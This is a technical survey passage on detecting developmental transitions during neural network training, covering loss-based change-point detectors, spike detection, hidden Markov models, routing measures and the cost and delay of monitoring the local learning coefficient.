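The loss falls throughout training, at a rate that keeps changing. Suppose that after t steps it is about 2 + 4t^(−0.3) nats, which is a typical shape for a loss curve. It falls by 0.095 nats between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but by 0.0004 nats between steps 100,000 and 101,000. Subtracting a constant rate of decline therefore does not remove the trend.

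The noise in the loss also changes during training. Each step's loss is computed on a different batch of examples, and if the batch shrinks to a quarter of its size, the noise doubles. A CUSUM with allowance 0.5 and threshold 4, both in units of the old noise, would then give a false alarm about every 18 readings instead of every 335. A high learning rate also adds noise, because large parameter changes make the loss jump up and down. When the schedule lowers the learning rate, the noise shrinks and the loss often drops quickly, which looks like a transition although only the schedule has changed.

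The training loss can also move when the training text changes, even if the network has learned nothing new, because some sources are harder to predict than others. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, trained language models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters on the same text in different orders. Sorting it by word frequency put more programming text early and more medical abstracts near the middle.

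Most detectors look for a lasting shift in level, but a transition usually changes the slope of the loss, which falls faster for a while and then returns to a slower decline. Barez and colleagues describe the visible sign as a local peak in the derivative of the loss and call this derivative the crudest tool for finding transitions. They warn that a flat derivative is no evidence that nothing happened, because most transitions are too small to show up in it.

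### Repairing the loss series

Computing the loss on a fixed set of held-out text removes the noise from changing batches, so any difference between two readings comes from the network. This takes extra computation, and it doesn't remove the jitter from a high learning rate.

Measuring time on a logarithmic scale makes the decline more even. In the example above, the loss falls by 0.095 nats when training doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 steps and by 0.024 nats when it doubles from 100,000 to 200,000. This is a fourfold difference, compared with about 250-fold over equal numbers of steps. However, detection delays, measured in steps, grow as the run goes on. If each reading comes 1% later than the one before, a delay of 18 readings puts the alarm about 20% later than the onset, which is near step 6,000 for an onset at step 5,000 and near step 600,000 for an onset at step 500,000.

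A detector can then monitor the residuals from a line fitted to recent readings. The fit has to use only past readings, because a line fitted to the whole run is already influenced by the transition. A short fitting window soon absorbs a slow transition into the trend, while a long one includes old readings that no longer describe normal progress.

A test for a change of slope suits the shape of a transition better. Suppose the slope changes by g standard deviations per reading and the old trend is known exactly. The i-th reading after the change is then g·i away from the trend and supplies (g·i)²/2 of evidence on average, so m readings supply about g²m³/6. Setting this equal to ln γ, the evidence needed for an average run length of γ, gives

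delay ≈ (6 ln γ / g²)^(1/3)

With γ = 10,000, a slope change of 0.05 standard deviations per reading takes about 28 readings to detect, and one of 0.01 takes about 82. Shrinking a slope change by a factor of five makes the delay about three times as long, compared with 25 times for a level shift. In practice these delays are longer, because the old trend has to be estimated and the noise is rarely independent.

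### Loss spikes

Engineers already run live detectors on the loss of large models, but these look for spikes, which are sudden jumps upward that interrupt training. *K2-V2* (2025) describes such a system for a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained for 1.25 million steps. At every step, the system looks at the last w loss values and reports a spike if both of these conditions hold:

- The lowest value in the window is above a floor, T_min.
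- The highest value in the window is above a peak level, T_max.

Suppose the normal loss is 2, the floor is 2.5, the peak level is 4 and the window is 50 steps. If the loss jumps to 5 and stays above 2.5 for 50 steps, the rule detects a spike. Detection always comes at least 50 steps after the loss first rises above the floor. A single reading of 6 does not trigger the rule, because the surrounding readings are below the floor. A steady plateau at 3 does not trigger it either, because no reading reaches 4.

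The system applies the rule at two levels of strictness. The looser one alerts the engineers. The stricter one, with a wider window and higher thresholds, also restarts training from the latest checkpoint before the alarm. This works only if the program saved no checkpoint between the start of the spike and the alarm. The team let narrow spikes pass because they often correct themselves and restarting wastes computation, but it had seen wide spikes sometimes harm the model's later performance. A severe spike near step 464,000 led to an automatic restart.

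This rule can't detect a developmental transition, because a transition typically lowers the loss and the lower level lasts. The team's second measure of spikes is easier to adapt. It compares the loss y with a running median m over the most recent 1% of the run:

z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance between the recent readings and their running medians, and the factor 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the noise is normal. The team counted any step with z above 5 as a spike, and most spikes came in the first 40% of training. They counted retrospectively, using the successful run's baseline even for abandoned branches, but the score itself needs only past readings.

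Reversing the sign of the score could let it detect sudden falls. However, if the loss falls steadily by an amount a per step, the baseline (the median over the last w steps) is roughly the loss w/2 steps ago, so normal readings are already about aw/2 below it. A faster decline widens this gap only gradually, so the score would catch an abrupt drop more easily than a change of slope.

### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth total

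Even a perfectly cleaned loss is an average, so abrupt improvements at different times add up to a smooth fall. Barez and colleagues describe a theory that the times differ because networks learn separate units of ability, and the data require some units more often than others.

Averaging the loss over all tokens also makes each change harder to detect. If a new skill lowers the loss by 1 nat on 0.5% of tokens, the average loss falls by only 0.005 nats. If the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, the shift is a quarter of a standard deviation, and the bound on delay for an average run length of 10,000 is about 295 readings. A monitor that averages only the affected tokens has 200 times fewer tokens and about 14 times as much noise, but the shift is the full 1 nat, or 3.5 standard deviations. The bound drops to about 1.5 readings.

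This requires knowing which tokens to watch. Kangaslahti and colleagues, whose work appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, developed a method called POLCA to find them without choosing a skill in advance. It has four steps:

1. At a series of checkpoints, it finds the directions in parameter space along which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions it has already found.
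2. For each example and each direction, it estimates how much of the change in loss between checkpoints came from movement in that direction. The main term is the example's gradient along the direction multiplied by the distance moved along it, and a second term corrects for curvature.
3. It adds up these changes to give a separate loss curve for each example and direction.
4. It groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

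They tested it on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits need a carry from the column to their right. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but did not separate out the digits that need a carry. The next table shows the highest share of carry digits in any group, and the share of groups with a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the total loss had already flattened.

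| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carry digits | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Change in ordinary loss | 0.524 | 0% |
| An earlier method that splits the loss by single parameters | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

They also applied it to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as commas after parenthetical phrases.

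The analysis is entirely retrospective. The directions come from checkpoints throughout the run, the method discards those along which the loss rose from the first checkpoint to the last, and the grouping compares complete curves. The formula that dates each breakthrough, which Chen and colleagues also used on BERT, needs later readings. Directions from a finished run also don't transfer in any obvious way to a new run with a different random starting point. A monitor could instead track the loss on groups of tokens chosen in advance, which takes little compute. In the addition task this would reveal the digit positions but miss the carrying skill, because digits with and without a carry have similar ordinary loss curves.

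*Quiet feature learning in algorithmic tasks* (2026) reports that networks learned intermediate steps of a computation before their loss on the task fell. Removing individual features that represented these steps hurt performance, so the eventual solution depended on them. No method that monitors only the loss can detect such features before the loss starts to move.

### Hidden Markov models

Another approach is to fit a hidden Markov model to several statistics that take little compute to collect. The model assumes that the training run is always in one of a few unobserved states, that it switches between them with fixed probabilities, and that the statistics have their own average and spread in each state. If the states correspond to stages of training, a switch marks a stage boundary.

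In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fitted a hidden Markov model to 14 statistics of the network's weights, such as their average size. They used the Baum–Welch algorithm, which alternates between estimating which state produced each reading and updating the description of each state. To choose the number of states, they held out 20% of the runs and used a score that penalises complexity.

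In one experiment, 40 small transformers learned addition modulo 113 from different random starting points. They reached the solution by several routes through the fitted states. Fast runs went directly from the first state to the final one, while slow runs passed through one or two extra states. The fast route began with a drop of 1.68 standard deviations in the size of the weights, and the slow routes began with a drop of 0.59 or 2.08. By contrast, 40 image classifiers all followed the same sequence of states.

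This work was retrospective because the researchers fitted the model to complete runs and defined a transition as an inflection in the loss that persists in later readings. They also state that their regression of convergence time on the states visited is not a forecast. Elgaar and Amiri later fitted a five-state model to runs with differently ordered text. The runs passed through the same sequence of states, and text order mainly changed how long they spent in each.

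A fitted hidden Markov model can estimate the current state during training by filtering, which calculates the probability of each state from the readings so far. After each new reading, filtering updates the old probabilities with the switching probabilities, multiplies each by how probable the new reading is in that state, and rescales them to add up to one. The other method, decoding, doesn't work during training because it finds the sequence of states that best explains the whole series, so a reading at step 10,000 can change the state assigned to step 5,000.

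The eleven readings from the CUSUM example show the difference. Suppose the readings average 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the system has a 1% chance per reading of switching permanently to the second state. Decoding all eleven readings correctly dates the switch to reading 6. But at reading 6, filtering gives the second state a probability of only 6%. The probability passes 50% at reading 10 and reaches 78% at reading 11. The decoded date in a study therefore doesn't show how long a live monitor would take to detect the switch.

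Researchers could build such a monitor by fitting the model to finished runs and then filtering a new one. The new run would have to resemble the old ones, and the statistics would need a fixed scale. Hu and colleagues standardised theirs with averages from up to the first 1,000 checkpoints, which are not all available early in a new run.

### Comparing 53 measures

*Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* compares 53 measures that need no knowledge of how the network solves its task. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model to the trajectory of each measure and checked how well it recovered the known training phases. The tasks were modular addition and a new multilingual version of it, in which the amount of data in each language controls how much successive transitions overlap.

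When transitions overlapped, recovery became worse for all 53 measures. Overlap also worsened recovery when the researchers fitted the hidden Markov model directly to validation accuracy, which suggests that the hidden Markov model is part of the problem. One likely reason is that it assigns each reading to a single state, whereas a network halfway through two transitions is in a mixture of phases. This matters for larger networks, which probably learn many skills at about the same time.

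The measures that most consistently did well at dividing a run into phases were prediction entropy, the effective dimension of the network's internal activity, and the LLC. Prediction entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability over possible answers, and effective dimension measures how many directions its activity uses. Prediction entropy needs only the network's outputs, so it takes almost as little compute as the loss. The comparison includes no detection delays or false-alarm rates.

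### Change points in checkpoint series

Other researchers have applied change-point methods to measurements from saved checkpoints. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) used PELT on Pythia, a family of public language models with many saved checkpoints. For each layer, small classifiers predict grammatical and other linguistic properties from the layer's activity, and the index measures how steeply their accuracy rises from the early layers to the late ones.

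The analysis used 19 checkpoints between steps 0 and 143,000, spaced roughly logarithmically. In a model with 410 million parameters, PELT found a change at step 256, where the average index rose from about 40 to 66. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, it found no change.

Both results are weak evidence. In the smaller model, the index peaks near 300 at step 1,000, which Rahbar attributes to a fault in the curve fitting, and from step 4,000 it mostly lies between 10 and 30. That is below its average before the supposed change, so the higher average depends on a few early readings. In the larger model, the index reaches 291 early and then collapses to almost zero, and Rahbar suspects the same fault.

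A different measure does show a change in the larger, 1.4-billion-parameter model. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) treats a model's internal activity as a flow through its layers, and two properties of this flow jump together between steps 256 and 512. A detector that finds no change may therefore be monitoring the wrong quantity.

Both analyses are retrospective. Rahbar also required each segment to contain at least three checkpoints, so even someone who reran PELT during training could not have reported the change at step 256 before step 1,000.

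Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, studied a model trained on 100 million words. For 67 grammatical categories, they compared how well it predicted correct sentences and similar incorrect ones. They dated the change in the gap between the two with a statistic they call CUSUM and with the software library ruptures, which contains PELT and similar methods.

Their CUSUM is an offline statistic, unlike the sequential detector of the same name, because it needs the complete series. For every possible boundary, it subtracts the average of all earlier gaps from the average of all later ones, and it picks the boundary with the largest absolute difference. The two methods often disagreed, as the average dates show.

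| Pattern | Categories | Average date by CUSUM | Average date by ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct preference early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Correct preference only late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong preference early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

For single categories the disagreement can be much larger. In one type of question, CUSUM dates the change to step 350 and ruptures to step 9,750. The CUSUM formula probably contributes, because it leaves out the usual weight for the number of checkpoints on each side of a candidate split. An average over two or three checkpoints is noisy, so the largest difference between the two averages easily appears near the start or end of the series. With 40 checkpoints, a split into 2 and 38 makes the noise in the difference 2.3 times as large as an even split does.

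### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

In mixture-of-experts language models, the routes that tokens take are another signal that takes little compute to measure. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied the routes that training examples take through OLMoE, a public model with 7 billion parameters, at ten evenly spaced checkpoints.

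They defined pathway distance as the number of edits needed to turn one example's sequence of experts into another's, and pathway consistency as how smoothly an example's routing changes from one layer to the next. After the model had learned a group of examples and its loss on them had stopped falling, pathway distance kept shrinking and the routes became smoother, while accuracy on related tests continued to rise. The next table shows how strongly each measure correlates with test accuracy across checkpoints. A useful loss should correlate negatively with test accuracy.

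| Subject | Pathway distance | Pathway consistency | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Programming | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Common sense | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.58 |
| Science | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.33 |

These strong correlations rest on at most ten checkpoints, because the researchers left out those before accuracy began its sustained rise. Any quantity that changes steadily during training, including the number of steps, would correlate strongly with steadily rising accuracy, so the result does not show that the measures mark when a transition happens.

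The analysis is also retrospective, because Li and colleagues count an example as learned only if its loss stays low and close to its value at the final checkpoint. A live monitor would need a different rule, such as the loss having been low and stable over the last few checkpoints. The routing measures require only the current model and some training text.

### A test with a known decline

Few studies have run sequential detectors on signals that take little compute where the true onset was known. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) comes close by damaging the training of an image model at a chosen step. One intervention cut the batch size from 256 images to 32. Within 25 batches, an indicator derived from the paper's theory moved clearly away from its value in the undamaged run, while the difference in the training loss was still within the noise. However, each type of damage was run only once, so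 the result gives no false-alarm rate.

In a fuller test, Kakati (2026, *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*) trained small image models on artificial images generated from three known factors. At each checkpoint, he used the same test images to measure how accurately a simple classifier-like readout could recover those factors from the model's internal features. In nine of ten runs with the standard settings, this accuracy rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. The loss trended downward throughout.

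Kakati then monitored eleven signals that need no labels, including the loss and several measures of how widely the features spread. After the decline, eight of the eleven had better values in the damaged models than in models that had not declined. He ran CUSUM, EWMA and Page–Hinkley on every signal, with thresholds set on control runs that used a different distribution of shapes. Even the best combination of signal and detector, chosen after seeing the results, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the training data) of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines. The best combinations also raised alarms in some runs without a decline.

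The detectors worked from past readings, but the onset was defined in retrospect as the first checkpoint after the peak at which accuracy had fallen by a fifth of its eventual drop. The test covered one image generator and three standard detectors, and thresholds from more similar control runs might have worked better. Kakati notes that the result does not prove that the decline is undetectable from these signals.

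The signals were no better for choosing a model to keep. In every run that declined, the checkpoint with the lowest loss came at or after the onset of the decline. Its accuracy was typically 0.21 lower than the best checkpoint's, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so choosing it was no better than keeping the last checkpoint.

One signal did detect most declines on time with few false alarms. It measures how evenly the differences between groups of related images spread across the directions of the feature space. It worked only because Kakati had accidentally grouped the images by energy, one of the three factors, and not by shape, so the groups differed mainly in energy. As energy became harder to read from the features, the differences spread more evenly and the signal rose. Building such groups requires knowing the factors that generated the images, and these are unknown for ordinary training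 data.

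## Monitoring the local learning coefficient

The LLC sometimes shows changes that the loss hides, and it was among the best of the 53 measures at dividing runs into phases. However, each reading takes thousands of extra gradient computations, and no published study appears to have run a detector on LLC readings during training. The evidence comes from finished runs, so a live monitor's delay has to be inferred from how researchers estimate the LLC and find stage boundaries in it.

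### Volume near a minimum

Suppose a network's parameters sit at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks toward zero, the volume shrinks approximately as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, and the constant c does not affect it. In all the examples below, m is 1, so the logarithm drops out. The law comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different parameter values can give the same predictions.

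The next table applies the law to losses that depend on two parameters, w₁ and w₂, with the minimum at zero.

| Loss near the minimum | Volume shrinks in proportion to | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | ε | 1 |
| 100w₁² + w₂² | ε | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

In the first row, the low-loss settings form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The second row describes a much steeper bowl with the same exponent, so the LLC does not measure curvature. The last two rows also show this, since neither has any curvature at the minimum but their LLCs differ. Each independent direction adds 1/2 to the LLC if the loss rises as a square along it, 1/4 if the loss rises as a fourth power, and nothing if the loss does not change.

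The LLC can also be interpreted in terms of information. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, point out that halving ε multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ). Specifying a parameter setting whose loss is twice as close to the minimum therefore takes about λ more bits, which is why researchers often treat a rising LLC as a sign that the network is becoming more complex.

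### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure this volume directly in millions of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues use an estimator that Edmund Lau and colleagues developed, which needs only the loss. It takes random samples of parameter settings around a checkpoint w*, favouring those with low loss, and calculates

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the inverse temperature. Their product sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

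The case of a single direction w shows why the estimator works. If the loss rises as aw², the samples' average loss is 1/(2nβ) above the minimum, whatever the value of a, and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. If the loss rises as aw⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) above the minimum and the result is 1/4. These values match the contributions in the volume law.

The samples come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of noisy training. Starting from w*, each sampling step does three things:

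1. It calculates the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, multiplies it by nβ and moves the parameters slightly downhill.
2. It pulls the parameters back toward w*. The strength of this pull is the localisation, γ.
3. It adds random noise to every parameter.

A sequence of such steps is called a chain. Researchers usually average over several chains, and they may discard the first steps of each, called the burn-in, because the chain has not yet settled into its typical range. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps on batches of 100 texts, with nβ at about 21.7. If a checkpoint had a loss of 4.0 nats and the loss along the chains averaged 5.5 nats, the estimate would be 21.7 × 1.5, or about 33. For a smaller transformer that solves regression problems, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each.

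The estimate depends on these settings. For a purely quadratic loss, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the contribution of a direction with curvature μ as

½ × r / (1 + r), with r = nβμ/γ

A steep direction with r = 9 contributes 0.45, and a shallow one with r = 0.1 contributes 0.045. The estimate is in effect a soft count of the directions steep enough to limit the sampler's movement. Unlike the true LLC, it can therefore rise when the loss merely gets steeper.

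Wang and colleagues expect their local learning coefficient estimates for transformers to rank parts of the network correctly, but they do not claim that the values are accurate, because the true values are unknown. A detector needs only changes in the estimate, but it cannot distinguish changes caused by the network from changes caused by the sampler.

The word "online" has a different meaning in this literature. The online LLC estimate that Hoogland and colleagues describe is a running average over the sampling steps at one checkpoint. They plot it to check that the chains have converged and have not drifted to a better minimum. The estimate does not show whether someone could detect a transition during training.

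### Why a transition might change the LLC

The theoretical reason for expecting the LLC to change at a transition comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner spreads its probability over all parameter settings and updates it as data arrive. It gives the most probability to the region with the lowest free energy, which after n examples is approximately

F ≈ n × loss + λ ln n

The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises a high LLC. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20. After 9,000 examples, B's lower loss counts for 90 in its favour and its higher LLC counts for 10 × ln 9,000 ≈ 91 against it, so the learner favours A by a factor of about 3. After 10,000 examples, these terms are 100 and 92, and the learner favours B by a factor of about 2,700. As the probability shifts abruptly from A to B, the loss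 falls and the LLC rises.

Neural network training isn't Bayesian updating, and Hoogland and colleagues treat the comparison as motivation for their method, not a proof. They cite a study of small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) in which both kinds of learning went through rapid transitions, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at each one. The formula also doesn't fully explain their results, because it describes learners that move to more complex solutions, but their language model's LLC fell during one stage. They call a full theoretical account of such falls an open problem.

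### Readings away from a minimum

The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is rarely at one. The formula still produces a number elsewhere, but that number may not measure the LLC. If the loss slopes downhill from the checkpoint, the sampling chains move to parameters with lower loss than the checkpoint, which makes the estimate negative.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculated that the estimate for an exactly linear loss is −(nβ)²h²‖g‖², where g is the gradient and h is the distance the sampler may move. In five small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the usual estimate averaged about −3,160 after the first epoch, turned positive between epochs 8 and 9, and reached about 370 at epoch 100. During the first few epochs, a detector monitoring this series would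 mostly have measured the slope of the loss.

Stronger localisation reduces the problem, and with enough of it Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training. They say it is surprising that the method works so far from a minimum and leave the explanation to future work. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which applies the estimator to agents that learn from rewards, also treats the estimate as an approximation to the true LLC only near a local minimum.

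Too much localisation makes the samples uninformative. Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the localisation strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little except the random noise.

Cai tried a different estimator, based on the variance of the loss along the chains, which needs no starting loss as a reference. Random variation between batches adds to this variance, so Cai evaluated each sampled setting on several batches to measure that contribution, then subtracted it. In all five networks, the corrected estimate fell by 86–88% to a minimum between epochs 37 and 49, then rose by 28–39% by epoch 100. The usual estimate had no such turning point.

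A stage boundary can therefore depend on the choice of estimator. The meaning of the turning point is also unclear, because the turning point disappeared when Cai removed the variance that a linear slope explains. The test covered a single small image classifier.

### Finding stage boundaries in a finished run

Hoogland and colleagues take the following steps to turn LLC readings into stage boundaries:

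1. They fit a smooth curve to the readings with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates each point from the readings around it.
2. They calculate the slope of the curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on.
3. They mark a boundary where the slope crosses zero, at a peak or a trough.
4. They also mark a boundary where the curve pauses without turning. The slope may not reach zero there, so they accept a point where its absolute value is at a local minimum and below a set tolerance.

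The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of logarithmic time, and the tolerance. Once these are set, the procedure needs no further human judgement.

In their two-layer language model, trained for 50,000 steps, the procedure gave these stages.

| Stage | Steps | What formed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Two-token statistics. The model's predictions came within 0.3 nats of the best possible using only the current token |
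| 2 | 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens, which require information about word order |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

During the third stage, the LLC fell from a peak to a trough. The stage boundaries do not perfectly separate the changes inside the network. The scores of the previous-token heads kept rising in the fourth stage. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before their attention or the model's output visibly changed.

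The number of plateaus may also differ between networks. A one-layer model had learned two-token statistics by the same step (900), but this was its second LLC boundary because its LLC had already dropped between steps 400 and 900. Someone monitoring a new kind of network would therefore not know in advance what its first or second boundary meant.

### Other starting points, data and measures

The first four stages appeared in all five runs that Hoogland and colleagues trained from different random starting points, but the fifth split into more stages in three of those runs. The researchers also found a consistent set of five stages in five runs of the regression transformer.

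Wang and colleagues later trained three more copies of the language model and reported less agreement. In some runs the LLC of the whole network never fell, so there was no third stage. They also estimated a separate LLC for each attention head by letting the sampler change only that head's weights. The estimates for the heads that memorise phrases began to fall after the second stage in every run, even when the total did not. Monitoring individual heads might therefore catch a change that monitoring the whole network misses, but it would require estimating 16 series instead of one, even in this small model.

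Estimates for single heads can also show that a stage contains several events. When Wang and colleagues measured the loss on computer code, the LLCs of the two induction heads peaked several thousand steps apart. They confirmed that the heads developed at different times by removing one head at a time.

The stage boundaries can also depend on the data on which the sampler measures the loss. Wang and colleagues repeated the whole-network estimate on children's stories, encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, several human languages and programming languages. Except on code, the curves looked much like the original shifted up or down, but the fall in the third stage flattened out on some datasets, and on others it ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500.

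They think the data are probably not the main cause, because they also raised nβ from 23 to 30. If they are right, a modest change to one sampler setting moved the start of a stage by 1,000 steps. A live monitor that takes a reading every 100 steps would have given its warning ten readings earlier or later for a reason unrelated to the network.

Researchers have also compared the LLC with measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. In the regression transformer, the Hessian's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) and its largest eigenvalue missed three of the four stage boundaries. The LLC has less of an advantage in the language model, where Wang and colleagues found that the trace showed the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at 6,500. The trace also kept rising after the fourth stage, when the LLC had mostly levelled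 off.

Estimating the trace takes about as much computation as estimating the LLC, and its settings are easier to choose. But the trace was less stable for individual heads, and plateaus in its curves were hard to tell from noise. Since the trace uses second derivatives at one point and the LLC uses first derivatives at many nearby points, agreement between them is reasonable evidence that a boundary is real.

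### Where the procedure uses later readings

Several parts of this procedure cannot work during training.

The Gaussian process smooths each point using readings from before and after it. The latest checkpoint has no later readings, so the estimated slope there is less certain and will change as more arrive. A boundary that seems to be at step 6,500 when training has reached step 6,700 may later move or vanish.

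A plateau can also be identified only after the curve has left it. At step 6,500 the LLC was at its highest value so far, as it had been for most of the run. Only later readings could show whether it would fall, as it did, or pause and continue to rise. The rule for identifying a pause has the same problem, since confirming a local minimum of the slope's absolute value requires a later reading at which that value is higher.

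People also choose the sampler's settings after the run has finished. Hoogland and colleagues tuned them for the regression transformer on its final checkpoint, then checked them on some earlier ones. They warn that settings that work well at the end can make the estimates diverge earlier in training. A live monitor needs good settings from the start, because changing them midway can cause a jump in the estimates that looks like a transition.

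Sampler settings from one run may not suit another. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) applied settings from one kind of network to another that had learned to generalise late, and obtained a local learning coefficient (LLC) of 157 ± 57 for the whole network. Sampling only one block of layers gave 147 ± 2.

### A rule that uses only past readings

A version of the procedure for live use could work like this:

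1. Before the run, choose the sampler settings and the tolerance on a finished run of a similar network, and do not change them afterwards.
2. At each new checkpoint, estimate the LLC and fit a straight line to the last 11 readings, with the logarithm of the training step on the horizontal axis.
3. If the slope of the line changes sign or its size falls below the tolerance, record a possible boundary.
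4. If the size of the slope is then above the tolerance for three readings in a row, confirm the boundary and raise an alarm.
5. Date the boundary five readings before the slope was closest to zero, because the line describes the middle of its window and not the end.

Acting on step 3 without waiting for confirmation would save time, but every random pause in the curve would cause an alarm.

The tolerance has to be large enough that noise rarely exceeds it. If the readings have independent noise with standard deviation σ, the slope of a line fitted to 11 of them has a standard error of about 0.095σ per reading, so a tolerance of three standard errors is about 0.29σ per reading.

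Suppose the LLC rises steadily to a peak and then falls at the same rate, dropping 10σ over 20 readings. Without noise, the fitted slope reaches zero five readings after the peak, first exceeds the tolerance on the eighth reading, and triggers the alarm on the tenth. If the total fall is less than about 6σ, the slope does not reach the tolerance and the rule usually misses the change.

The rule has no guaranteed average run length. Successive slopes share ten of their eleven readings, so they are strongly autocorrelated. Measuring the false-alarm rate for the third stage would require control runs in which the LLC does not fall. The runs without a third stage that Wang and colleagues found could serve as these controls.

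### What each reading costs

With the settings for the language model, one LLC estimate takes 20 × 200 = 4,000 sampling steps. Each sampling step needs a gradient on 100 texts, as does each training step, so estimating the LLC every 100 training steps should take about 40 times as much computation as training. The reported ratio is similar, as training took about 6 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) and estimating the LLC at all the checkpoints took about 200 hours.

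Using fewer chains takes much less compute. For further runs on TPUs, Google's specialised chips, Hoogland and colleagues reduced estimation time to about 2 TPU-hours, compared with 1.5 for training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports about one TPU-hour of estimation per training run for small regression models, using 8 chains of 4,000 steps.

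Hoogland and colleagues found that the compute needed for an estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The compute for a training step does too, so the relative overhead depends mainly on the number of sampling steps per training step. Wang and colleagues used 4 chains of 200 steps, or 800 sampling steps per reading. With batches of the same size, a monitor limited to 10% extra compute could take a reading only once every 8,000 training steps. The whole third stage lasted about 2,000 steps, so it could pass between two readings.

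### Noise in the readings

Estimates from individual chains vary widely, but an average over chains is steadier. In the regression transformer, the standard deviation between estimates with different random seeds was only 4.2 on average. Hoogland and colleagues also reused the same random seed at every checkpoint, so every set of chains received the same batches and noise. This makes the curve smoother, and a live monitor could do it too.

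Noise is a larger problem late in training. Hoogland and colleagues drew no conclusions from the extra boundaries in the fifth stage because the readings there were too noisy.

Using logarithmic time makes this worse. The slope per unit of logarithmic time is the slope per step multiplied by the step number, so the same noise in the readings causes about seven times as much noise in the slope at step 45,000 as at step 6,500. To compensate, the line would have to be fitted to about 40 readings instead of 11. With a reading every 100 steps, its slope would then describe the network as it was nearly 2,000 steps earlier.

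With a reading every 100 steps, only nine or ten readings come before the first boundary at step 900, too few for a window of 11. A live monitor would need more frequent readings at the start of training, but the local learning coefficient estimate is least reliable then because the loss is still falling steeply.

### The delay budget

The delays from each source add up. The next table applies the past-only rule to the start of the third stage, with a reading every 100 steps and the 10σ fall from the earlier example.

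| Source of delay | Assumption | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint spacing | The peak comes, on average, halfway between two readings | 50 |
| Estimation time | 20 chains run at the same time on 20 GPUs while training continues | 170 |
| Smoothing | The line describes the middle of its 11 readings | 500 |
| Confirmation | The slope must grow past the tolerance and stay there | 500 |
| Total | | about 1,220 |

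The alarm would come near step 7,700, more than halfway through the third stage but about 800 steps before the fourth, in which the induction heads form. This would be a useful warning, although it depends on a clean peak, a large fall and well-chosen settings.

Estimation time could easily become the largest part of the detection delay. One reading takes about 24 minutes on a single GPU, during which the network trains for about 3,300 steps. Running the chains in parallel shortens the wait, but keeping up with a single-GPU training run would take about 33 GPUs. Pausing training during each estimate removes the delay in steps, but the six-hour run would then take more than 200 hours on one GPU.

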